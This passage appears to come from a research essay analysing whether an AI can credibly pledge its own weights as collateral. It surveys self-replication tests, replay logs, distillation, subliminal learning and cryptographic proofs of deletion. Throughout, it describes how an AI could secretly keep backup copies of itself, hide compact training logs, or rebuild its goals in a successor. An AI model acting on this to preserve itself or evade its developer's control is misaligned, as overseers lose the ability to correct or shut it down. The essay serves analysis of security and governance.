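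In May 2026 Palisade Research went further and tested the whole process. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some of the models copied weights and their supporting software to another computer on a test network. The researchers had told them to do this and had deliberately built weaknesses into the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who did not take part, thought a company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network at each step would be very conspicuous. Kimi K3's file is more than fifteen times that size.

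The newest results came from Anthropic in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. It also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the process.

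None of these tests involved an AI hiding a copy from a partner. That is easier than what the tests required in that A only has to leave a file somewhere and can figure out how to run it later. But it is harder in that a model in ordinary use works through text and software tools, usually without access to its own weights file, and its developer may be watching for large transfers.

But an AI that can pledge its weights on its own initiative has already overcome those obstacles. If A can send its weights to a holder, it can probably send them elsewhere too. In the last section, lending stopped being worthwhile for B once one in five givers had a secret backup, and nearly all AIs that can deliver the file themselves can probably make one. If the developer delivers the file instead, A may have no secret copy, but the developer very likely does.

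## Can a distilled or retrained successor replace destroyed weights?

Suppose the holder has deleted the pledged file and every other copy, including the developer's, is gone. A could still repeat the original training run step by step (replay), train another model to imitate the lost one (distillation), or train a new model in the ordinary way. Each route has its own replacement cost, c, and fidelity, f.

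### Replay: a training log as a backup

Training is a long calculation. A program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Anyone who starts from the same weights and repeats the same arithmetic in the same order will end up with the same final weights.

Repeating a training run exactly takes careful record-keeping. The order of the examples matters, because each adjustment depends on the weights left by the last one. Training also uses random numbers, but the generator gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so a log only has to record the seeds. The optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight, usually keeps running averages of past adjustments for every weight. Two models with identical weights but different averages will drift apart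 as soon as training resumes. The chip matters too, because computers round as they add, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system built to record training so that a developer can delete a person's data by rerunning the training without that person's examples. For each small batch, the log stores 32 bytes, including the seed and the size of the adjustment, and a second file lists the examples in order.

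Abdullah X replayed a training run on each of Pythia 160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 2.8B without deleting any examples, which is the test that matters for a pledge. All three replays matched the original bit for bit, in both the weights and the optimiser's averages. Replays with some examples deleted also matched, provided that the program left blanks where those examples had been. When it packed the remaining examples into new batches instead, the weights came out different.

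The log for Pythia 2.8B takes up 4.1 megabytes, while a checkpoint takes up 11.1 gigabytes. The log is small enough to email, and somebody looking for hidden weights would have no reason to notice it. A would also need the training data, the software and the starting checkpoint. Abdullah X's runs all started from existing models, but a run from scratch starts from random numbers, which a seed can regenerate. The data may take up far more space than the weights, but a developer has ordinary reasons to keep it.

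Replay saves no computing. Replaying Pythia 2.8B took 53 minutes, the same as the original run. For a large model, c is therefore the computing bill for the whole run, and the delay is the length of that run. But A would not have to repeat the failed experiments that came before it. Going by Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's spending, replaying a model could cost far less than developing it did.

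Since f is 1, A's loss is c. If the run costs 60 and the temptation is 30, the pledge binds. But an old checkpoint can lower c, because A then has to repeat only part of the run. In one of the deletion tests, replay started from a checkpoint at step 750 of 1,266, which left about 41% of the run to repeat. If A still has a checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through, c falls from 60 to 6, which is less than the temptation, so the pledge no longer binds.

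Nobody has shown that this works for the models A would most want to pledge. Abdullah X used a single chip for each short run and kept the same type of chip and the same software for the replay. Large developers train on thousands of chips and would also have to control the order in which those chips combine their results. Recording has to start before training does. Repeating the training of a model that learned partly from its own attempts at problems would also require a log of those attempts, or an exact way to regenerate them. INTELLECT-2 would be especially hard to repeat because its contributors joined and left during the run.

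An honest A could make replay impossible by drawing its random numbers from a physical source of noise and not recording them. But B would have to believe that A hadn't recorded them, and a list of random numbers is easy to hide.

### Distillation: how it works and what A must have kept

Distillation involves a teacher, here the lost model, and a student. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large number of prompts and the student trains on the answers. A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the student learns to assign the same ones. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

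D = Σ p_T(v) × [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the teacher gives "leave" 0.8 and "stay" 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5, then D is about 0.19. It would be 0 if the student matched the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average of D over many texts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) mostly uses a version that swaps the two models in the formula and has the student write the texts.

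A can't query a model that no longer exists, so it must either have trained the student in advance or have saved enough of the teacher's output. If it trained the student in advance, it has already paid for the training, and that expense won't deter it. Saved answers can teach a student a lot. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), training a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the written-out reasoning of three commercial models raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On MATH, a harder set, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on the reasoning, not much above the 11% it reached with final answers.

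People other than A may hold the saved output. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with AI models as a way of distilling the models that is hard to stop. If the pledged model had many users, A might be able to buy some of its output from them.

### How much capability reaches the student?

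*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares students in three model families with their teachers and with baselines, which are models of the student's size trained without the teacher. It compares their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the OLMo-2 family, the teacher had a loss of 3.41, the baseline 3.67 and the student 3.44, so distillation closed 88% of the gap between baseline and teacher. It closed about 81% of the gap in the Qwen-3 family, but only about 17% in the Pythia family.

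These averages can hide particular losses. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks at least one student did worse than before distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" and argues that a student can match its teacher on the main test and still have lost other abilities. This matters to A as well as B, because A might discover only after breaking the agreement that its successor can't do something it needs. An A that worries about this expects to lose more and has more reason to stay honest.

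### Do dispositions come along too?

A may want the successor to share the lost model's preferences and habits, including ones A couldn't list. Research on subliminal learning tests whether a student model picks up traits nobody meant to teach it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. There was no reference to the animal in the numbers, yet student models trained on them sometimes came to prefer it too. The 2026 paper's title attributes this effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

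*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits, again using training data unrelated to the trait. In the experiments below, the teacher and student were the same model, called the base model, before their special training.

| What the teacher does | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% (student before training) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
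| Answers in French if the prompt has a woman's name | 0.0% (prompts with men's names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at an unwinnable chess game | 10.9% (student before training) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The students picked up roughly a quarter to a half of what they could have. A would probably do better on the skills it knew about, because it could train the successor on them directly. The table is a better guide to traits A didn't know about.

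Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher model on an arbitrary mathematical function that the student could not have learned elsewhere. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, but one trained only on the teacher's text did no better than predicting the average. Old conversation logs usually contain text without probabilities, so a successor built from them could miss skills that never came up in those conversations.

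### The missing base model

Cloud and colleagues found that the animal preference passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that when the two models start from the same weights, training on the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, even if the output is about something else.

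Later results conflict on how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a letter-counting skill didn't transfer to a student from another family. That student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for one whose teacher lacked the skill. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer under every condition they tested, including between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, although not in every pair of models.

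The transfer they found was usually much weaker, though. Among the students that beat every comparison model, those with the same base as the teacher typically became 35 percentage points more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the typical gain was under 1 point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows a similar gap between students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. The gap may depend on the training method, because a shared base gave no consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities.

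So B should ask which base model the pledged weights came from and whether A still has it. If the base is an open-weight model, A could download it, train it on the lost model's saved output, and recover more of that model's dispositions than it could by training an unrelated model.

The copy might still differ slightly from the original. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a preference that is close to the teacher's but not identical. Most of these experiments measure a liking for some animal, and the more complicated traits that Dubiński and colleagues tested are somewhat artificial. It's unclear how well the results predict whether an AI's long-term goals would transfer.

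### Distillation on an industrial scale

In 2026, several developers complained that competitors were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model while this was going on, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

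Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports a larger case, in which Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and nobody had independently verified the claim. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, says OpenAI blamed Moonshot for the attempt.

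The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in the matter, but if they are broadly right, competitors can collect a useful amount of output within weeks and think it worth the effort. At ten kilobytes of text per exchange, 16 million exchanges would fill only 160 gigabytes, about a tenth of the size of Kimi K3's file. If the pledged model was ever open to the public, some of its abilities may also survive in a rival's product, which whoever holds the pledged weights could not delete.

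The number of exchanges is a poor measure of fidelity. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese developers now combine distillation with several other training methods, so it would be hard to tell how much of the finished model's ability came from the teacher. Anthropic thinks distilled copies of its models are unlikely to keep their safeguards. This suggests capabilities survive distillation better than dispositions do, but a competitor has little reason to preserve the safeguards, whereas A might try hard to preserve its own goals in a successor.

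### Fresh training: a hostage that loses value

If A has neither a log nor any saved output, it can still train a new model from scratch. The old data and methods would help, but A needs nothing from the lost model itself. This requires another full training run, which for a large model probably means a delay of months.

That cost falls over time as developers find more efficient methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Take the retrained model from the earlier table, with K = 100, c = 60 and f = 0.9. If c halves every eight months, A's loss after t months is

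L = 60 × 2^(−t/8) + 10

L is 70 when A signs and about 46 after six months, so a pledge against a temptation of 30 still binds when A has to leave the cluster. After thirteen months, L is just under 30, so the pledge no longer binds, even though nobody has copied the weights. B could keep the agreement short or ask for more security over time, as lenders do when collateral loses value. Replay doesn't get cheaper this way, because A has to repeat the old methods exactly, on the old type of chip.

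A might not have to train the new model itself. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Suppose A pledges the most capable model in the world and cares only about that model's capabilities. If that lag holds, A can download an equally capable model about halfway through its six months on the cluster. L then falls almost to zero before A has to decide whether to leave. A specialised model may hold its value longer, since nobody else may ever build an equivalent.

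The pledged model can also lose value because better models make it obsolete. This lowers K, and once K is below 30, the pledge fails even if A cannot replace the file.

### What counts as a replacement?

A successor could fully replace the destroyed weights for one giver and be worthless to another, depending on whether the giver values the exact file, what the model can do, the goals it pursues, or its unbroken history as one particular model.

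| What A values | Replay | Distillation | Fresh training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact file | Yes | No | No |
| Capabilities | Yes | In part | Yes, given time |
| Goals | Yes | In part, probably better with the same base model | Only if A can instil them |
| An unbroken history | No | No | No |

Replaying the training run satisfies everyone except a giver that cares about history. The replayed file contains the same weights as the original, but they come from a second training run, and the original still ended when the holder deleted it. Such a giver might object to an ordinary backup for the same reason. Or it might take a looser view of history and accept a student model that had learned from the original.

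Most givers would probably value more than one of these things. Suppose A values the file at 100 units, 60 for its capabilities and 40 for its goals. A distilled successor that costs 10 and preserves 90% of the capabilities and 25% of the goals is worth 64, so A loses 46, including the cost. If A instead downloads an equally capable open model at a cost of 1, it keeps none of the goals and loses 41. Both losses exceed a temptation of 30, so the pledge still binds, but only because A cares about the goals. If all 100 units lay in capabilities, the download would reduce A's loss to 1.

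A gains by claiming to care about whatever is hardest to replace, so it is safer for B to assume that A cares only about capabilities. On that assumption, few general-purpose models would be worth much as hostages.

### Could A build a successor that shares its goals?

Developers don't know how to ensure that an AI has the goals they intend, and an AI training a successor may have the same difficulty. In *Successor alignment*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, elifland and niplav define successor alignment as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned with themselves. If A can't solve it, f is low for any giver that cares about goals, and the pledge may bind after all.

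Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes the fullest case that it is hard for an AI to pass its goals to a successor. The successor may end up with different goals even if the AI trains it with the same reward that shaped its own, an option human developers don't have, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward. For example, one AI was rewarded for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When it moved to a version with plenty of keys, it kept collecting all of them, including those it had no use for.

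In Salib's main example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting paper clips works better and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI wanted metal bent and now has a capable rival for the metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of weights and transfer them, which nobody knows how to do. Salib concludes that AIs would find it about as hard to align other AIs as humans do. Salib also expects that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so the first AI couldn't count on it to change back.

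A successor with the wrong goals could be worse than none, which would make f negative. A would then forgo a replacement and lose the full 100, as with an ordinary hostage. Even if a successor preserved half of the original's value at a cost of 10, A would lose 60, twice the temptation.

There are several ways around the argument, though. Replay reproduces the goals along with everything else, so A doesn't have to understand them. Salib warns that an exact copy may be a rival if its goals refer to itself, such as "maximise the metal that I bend". But in that case the pledged model was already a rival to A, and its replacement is no worse. Subliminal learning suggests that distillation can also pass on unidentified traits, though so far only partially. Salib is also writing about successors more capable than their makers, whereas a replacement only has to be as good as the lost model. A may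 find a model no stronger than itself easier to test and correct.

How A got the pledged model also matters. If A trained it and gave it the right goals, A may know how to do so again, and f could be high. If A tried and failed, the model was never worth much to A, and K is low. The argument is strongest when A gave the model the right goals by luck, or when somebody else built it and A can't repeat what they did.

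A could also solve the problem during the agreement, and f would then rise without B knowing. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor first, then learn to improve themselves, and only later learn to align what they build. If that order is right, there will be a period when AIs can train capable successors but can't reliably pass on their goals. A pledged model with the right goals would be hard to replace during that period, unless someone had kept a copy, a complete training log or a good enough student.

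## What can cryptography prove about copies?

A hidden copy is usually the easiest of these fallbacks, so B would like proof that A doesn't have one. Cryptography is much better at proving that a party does have a file. The party can prove it by answering questions that nobody could answer without the file. Failing to answer doesn't prove that a party lacks the file, because a party that has it can fail on purpose.

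### Proving that a file still exists

A proof of retrievability shows that somebody still has a complete file. In a simple version, the owner splits the file into numbered blocks, with enough redundancy to recover the file if 1% of them are lost. The owner also computes a fingerprint of the whole file, a few dozen bytes long, that anyone can use to check a single block. A checker asks for blocks at random. If more than 1% are missing, 460 requests will reveal the loss about 99% of the time. If every requested block passes, the checker can be confident that the whole file is recoverable after seeing only a small part of it.

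A proposal from 2026 would apply this to retired AI models. A developer would register a fingerprint when it archived a model, then regularly publish a short proof that it still had the file. The proofs would reveal nothing about the weights, though this takes more cryptography than the simple version. The developer would not have to send the file anywhere, so the scheme would create no new copies. But a developer could register and store a file of zeros instead, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the real model.

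In a weights pledge, the holder could use such proofs to reassure A that the file was still there. They would rarely help B, who would learn something only if A produced blocks of the pledged file while the holder had it. That would show that A had another copy or access to the holder's.

### Proving that nothing restricts the use of a secret

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes a stronger kind of proof about possession. An ordinary proof of knowledge tests whether someone knows a secret, such as the key for signing an electronic ballot, but a person can pass without having full control of the secret. Suppose a voter generates her key inside a secure chip that never reveals it and signs ballots for only one candidate. With the chip's help she can pass the test, but she can't vote for anyone else. She can therefore sell her vote, because the buyer knows she can't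 go back on the deal. The paper calls such a key encumbered.

A proof of complete knowledge rules this out by showing that the voter has access to the key itself. In one scheme, a secure chip runs a program that gives her the key on request, and the chip certifies that it is running this program. In the other, she must solve a puzzle before a deadline with the help of a cryptocurrency-mining chip. Mining chips accept only unencrypted inputs, so solving the puzzle very probably exposes the key to her.

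If A gave such a proof for the key to an encrypted weights file, it would show that A was free to decrypt and copy the weights. B wants the key to be encumbered, with a secure chip holding the only copy and letting A run the model without extracting the weights. B would then have to trust the chip, and Kelkar and colleagues note that researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a widely available design. B would also have to know that neither the key nor the weights had ever existed outside the chip.

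### Why no message can prove deletion

*Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) points out that a server can't prove it kept no backup of ordinary data, because nobody can detect the act of copying. Suppose an honest server could follow some procedure to delete a file and convince a client that it had done so. A cheating server could first copy the file to a drive the client doesn't know about, then follow the same procedure on the original. The client would receive exactly the same messages in both cases, so it would have to accept both or reject both. Adding more rounds or harder questions doesn't help, because the cheating server can answer them all just as an honest one would.

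Encryption doesn't help either. If A encrypts the weights and offers to delete the key, A could still keep a copy of the key, which at 32 bytes is much easier to hide than a terabyte of weights.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a safe without the key and he returns it unopened, he has given up any chance of reading the papers inside. If she sends him an encrypted file, he can return it but keep a copy, which he can read if he ever gets the key.

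The argument assumes that the cheater has spare storage and that the data can be copied. Proofs of secure erasure are meant to take away the spare storage, and quantum cryptography replaces ordinary data with something that nobody can copy.

### Filling a device's memory

Researchers designed proofs of secure erasure for cheap connected devices, such as sensors, that might contain malware. The verifier knows how much memory the device has, fills all of it with random data, and checks that the device has stored the data. If it has, there is no room left for the malware. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) describes a simple version in which the verifier asks for the same data back.

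Suppose a device with 100 bits of memory keeps a 10-bit secret. The verifier sends it 100 random bits to store and return, but random data can't be compressed to fit in the remaining 90 bits. The device can distinguish at most 2^90 of the 2^100 possible messages, so its chance of returning the right one is at most 1 in 1,024. If it keeps just one bit, its chance is at most one in two per round, but its chance of passing all twenty rounds of a test with fresh data each time is less than one in a million.

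In a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik, the device returns only a short fingerprint of the data. The last bits to arrive are the key, so the device can't start computing the fingerprint until it has received everything. Other protocols send only a short seed, from which the device has to compute enough data to fill its memory.

### What if the device has help?

A device can defeat the basic scheme by forwarding the random data to another machine, which stores the data and computes the answer while the device keeps its old contents. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, say that designers have long known about this attack, and that most earlier protocols assumed the device could not communicate with anyone else. To ensure that, the verifier might have to jam nearby radio signals or put the device in a Faraday cage, which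 blocks them. Trujillo-Rasua points out that jamming may be illegal in some wireless bands and that attackers can get around it.

Bursuc and colleagues use a time limit instead. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier requests randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and rejects any answer that arrives late. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an answer received less than a microsecond after the request was sent must have come from within about 150 metres. The device can communicate freely with its helper, provided that the helper is too far away to answer in time. They proved three protocols secure on that assumption.

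Trujillo-Rasua had already proposed a timed protocol and proved, in an abstract model, that no protocol works if the helper can be right next to the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues found a flaw in the timed protocol that let the device discard data during the questioning, once later questions could no longer reach it.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven protocols on three small chips, each connected by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away. The table gives total times for five of the protocols on two of the chips, each measured with whichever hash function (the routine that computes fingerprints) was fastest.

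| How the device fills its memory | Share erased | Must the device be isolated? | 2 KB on a slower chip | 8 KB on a faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives random data | All, but without a formal proof | Yes | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Computes data from a seed | All | Yes | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Computes data from a seed, by a method that scales better | 1/32 | Yes | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Receives random data, then answers timed questions | 90% | No | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
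| Computes data from a seed, then answers timed questions | 90% | No | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

The 90% figure depends on the verifier asking 71 timed questions. A device that had dropped a tenth of its blocks would pass 71 random checks with probability 0.9^71, or about 1 in 1,800. The formal guarantee allows it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The verifier would have to ask hundreds of questions to guarantee 99%.

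The remaining tenth matters more for weights than for a sensor. On a two-terabyte drive it is 200 gigabytes, which is too small for Kimi K3's file but more than enough for a smaller model distilled from it or a replay log. The program that runs the check also takes up memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues found that the protocols' code used between 274 and 1,876 bytes, not counting the hash function. A cheat who could write a slightly shorter program might save enough space to hold a 32-byte key.

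### Even a perfect result covers one device

Kimi K3's file is about 200 million times as large as the 8 kilobytes in these tests, but a ten-gigabit connection could fill a two-terabyte drive with random data in under half an hour, so size alone isn't a serious obstacle. The bigger problem is that A's data centre is full of machines that could act as helpers. An ordinary solid-state drive takes tens of microseconds to find a block, and in that time a signal could travel to a machine several kilometres away and back. A time limit long enough for the drive to respond would therefore not rule out a helper in the next rack.

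B could try to fill every drive in the building, but it would have to keep them all full at once, or A could keep moving the file to a drive that wasn't full. B would also need to know each drive's true capacity. Solid-state drives contain spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, and a dishonest owner could alter a drive to report less space than it has.

Even if B managed all this, A could have sent a copy to another country the day before. A could then pass the test on every drive in the building without cheating and still have the weights. Proofs of secure erasure can therefore show that a particular machine holds no copy, but finding all the machines requires physical inspection.

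### Data that nobody can copy

Quantum cryptography addresses the copying itself. A sender can write a bit into a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, in either of two ways, called bases. The computational basis uses the states 0 and 1, and the Hadamard basis uses + and −, each of which is an equal combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit in the sender's basis gives the right bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

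The no-cloning theorem states that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Sattath (2022), in *Uncloneable Cryptography*, gives a short proof. Quantum operations are linear, which means that their effect on a superposition follows from their effect on each part. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Given +, which is (0 + 1)/√2, the machine must produce

(00 + 11)/√2

But two separate copies of + would be

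(00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2

These are different states, so a machine that correctly copies 0 and 1 can't copy +.

Certified deletion lets a recipient prove that it can no longer recover some encrypted data. In a simplified version of Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice sends Bob four qubits without telling him which basis she used for each. The first and third contain data, and the second and fourth are traps.

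| | Qubit 1 | Qubit 2 | Qubit 3 | Qubit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's basis | Computational | Hadamard | Computational | Hadamard |
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If Bob measures everything in the Hadamard basis | Random | 0 | Random | 1 |
| If Bob measures everything in the computational basis | 1 | Random | 0 | Random |

To delete the data, Bob measures all four qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends Alice the results. She ignores the first and third and checks that the other two, the traps, are 0 and 1. His measurement irreversibly destroys the data. If he reads the data first by measuring in the computational basis, he ruins the traps and has to guess their values, so he passes one time in four. With twenty traps he would pass less than one time in a million.

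Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, who proposed a similar scheme, found that Bob can cheat on a small scale. If he reads one of the four qubits and deletes the rest, he passes three times out of four, and with a long message and few traps he would nearly always pass. Broadbent and Islam prevent this by using the data qubits to make a mask that hides the message, instead of storing the message in them. Alice computes the mask from all the data bits together, so knowing one or two of them tells Bob practically nothing.

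This works only if Bob deletes the data before he gets the decryption key. With both the key and the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing the traps and still produce a valid certificate. This is a serious limitation for weights, because A normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and the decrypted weights are ordinary numbers that can be copied. Certified deletion therefore can't prove that A has no copy of a model it has used. At most, A could use it to prove that it had destroyed an encrypted backup it had never opened.

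Storing the qubits is another difficulty. Honest users of the scheme only have to prepare and measure single qubits, which present equipment can do. But Bob has to preserve them until he deletes them. A's pledge has to last six months, and Sattath wrote in 2022 that qubits on the major quantum computing platforms lasted less than a second. Protecting every bit of Kimi K3's file this way would take more than 12 trillion qubits. Encrypting the file in the ordinary way and using qubits only for the key would take far fewer, but the result would be only as secure as the ordinary encryption.

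### Deletion without a quantum client

In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (September 2026), Kalai and Raizes remove the need for Alice to have quantum equipment. She exchanges ordinary messages with a server, which ends up with a quantum ciphertext that it can later prove it has deleted.

Alice picks a function whose inputs come in pairs, with both members of a pair giving the same output. Finding a pair is hard without a secret, called the trapdoor, that only Alice has. The server runs the function on a superposition of all the inputs and measures the output, which leaves it with a superposition of the two inputs that give that output. Further steps put either a plus or a minus sign between the two, and the sign hides one bit of Alice's message.

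Measuring in the Hadamard basis gives a result that someone with the decryption key can use to work out the sign and read the bit. To delete the bit, the server instead measures in the computational basis, which gives one of the two inputs and destroys the sign. Anyone, not just Alice, can verify the deletion by running the function on that input and checking the result.

The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers. Kalai and Raizes think it unlikely that any scheme of this type could resist a server with unlimited computing power, because Alice's ordinary messages determine the quantum state and nobody can make the server delete them.

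Alice can also audit the server through a proof of no intrusion, in which the server convinces her that no third party could decrypt her data even with the key. The check doesn't destroy the ciphertext. She can also retrieve her data and have the server delete it in the same step.

This audit comes closest to a proof that no other copy exists, but it protects the party that uploads the data from the party that stores it. In a weights pledge, B needs protection from A, the uploader. The holder could use such an audit to show A that it had not leaked the encrypted file, but the protocol would not reveal whether A had kept the original.

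Kalai and Raizes' result is theoretical. Alice would need only an ordinary computer, but the server would have to run the function on a superposition, complete an interactive proof without disturbing the state, and store that state for as long as the data was worth keeping. That would probably require a large, error-corrected quantum computer, whereas Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only single-qubit operations.

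The method also works with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In principle, A could then use a model without ever seeing its weights and later prove that it had deleted them. But running a large model under this encryption would be extremely slow even without the quantum part.

### Programs that run but can't be copied

In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asks whether a quantum state could let its owner run a program as often as they liked without being able to make a second working version. If the pledged model existed only as such a state, A would give up the model by handing over the state.

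Sattath explains the security requirement as a game. A pirate receives one protected program and sends whatever it likes to two accomplices, who can't talk to each other. Both accomplices then receive the same random input and have to give the program's output for it. One can always succeed by using the original program, so the protection works if the other can do little better than guess.

Aaronson proved that copy-protection is possible for any program that nobody can learn from its inputs and outputs, but only in an idealised model where everyone, including pirates, has access to a black box that performs a certain quantum operation. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved the same result in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* using a black box that computes an ordinary function.

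In this scheme, one locked program gives a random mask for each input, and another gives the real output combined with that mask. A user needs both results to recover the output. A digital signature on the bit 0 unlocks the first program, and a signature on the bit 1 unlocks the second. The user also receives a quantum token that can produce either signature but never both.

An honest user gets around that limit by keeping the signature in superposition while the first program checks it, without ever recording it. The user then reads the mask, restores the token and repeats the process with the second program. Two accomplices can't both run the protected program, because someone could then extract a signature on 0 from one of them and a signature on 1 from the other, which the token makes impossible.

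In practice, scrambled code would have to replace the black boxes. Under certain assumptions, Ananth and La Placa showed that this can't work for every program. They constructed artificial programs that no scheme can protect, even though nobody can learn them from their inputs and outputs. In 2022, Sattath knew of no scheme that worked without black boxes for any class of programs. For a language model, a quantum computer would also have to run the entire model inside the scrambled code.

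Aaronson and colleagues also describe a weaker method, copy detection, for programs that can carry a watermark (a mark that nobody can remove without breaking the program). The seller marks the program with the serial number of a quantum banknote and supplies the two together. A pirate can copy the program but not the banknote, so buyers can recognise a pirated version. This might stop A from selling a secret copy, but A could still run it.

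### Why a learnable program can't be protected

Aaronson also proved a limit on copy-protection that better hardware can't remove. Call a program learnable with error δ if some efficient procedure can query it and then produce a substitute that is right on at least 1 − δ of the inputs, weighted by how often each comes up. Suppose a program multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. If 0 gives 7 and 1 gives 10, the program must compute 3x + 7, and you no longer need the original.

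The proof shows how a pirate with one protected program can make as many substitutes as it likes:

1. The protected program gives the right answer almost every time, since otherwise it would be useless to honest customers.
2. The pirate runs the learning procedure and uses the protected program to answer its questions.
3. These questions don't wear the program out. If a measurement has probability 1 − ε of giving a particular result, then after getting that result the pirate can restore the state to within √ε of what it was. When ε is tiny, the damage stays negligible even after many questions.
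4. The learning procedure produces a substitute that is wrong on at most a share δ of the inputs, plus a negligible amount. The pirate repeats the procedure for each extra substitute.

If a program can be learned with error δ, no copy protection can force pirated versions to have an error rate much higher than δ.

Whether a program counts as learnable this way depends on how much weight each input gets. Random guesses will almost never reveal a password checker's correct password, but a substitute that always answers "no" would still match the checker on nearly every random input, even though it would be useless for checking passwords. For the checker to count as unlearnable, the correct password has to come up often enough for mistakes on it to matter.

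### Are large neural networks learnable?

Whether large models are learnable in the theorem's sense is unsettled. Distillation is a form of approximate learning, and the measurements in the last section show that students recover much of what their teachers can do, but this doesn't prove that copy-protecting a large model is impossible.

One difficulty is that the theorem applies to families of programs, not to a single finished model. An efficient procedure here is one whose computation grows only moderately as the programs get larger. If the pledged model were the only possibility, a "learner" could have the weights built in and wouldn't need to query the model. To apply the theorem, someone would have to specify which other models the pledged one might have been.

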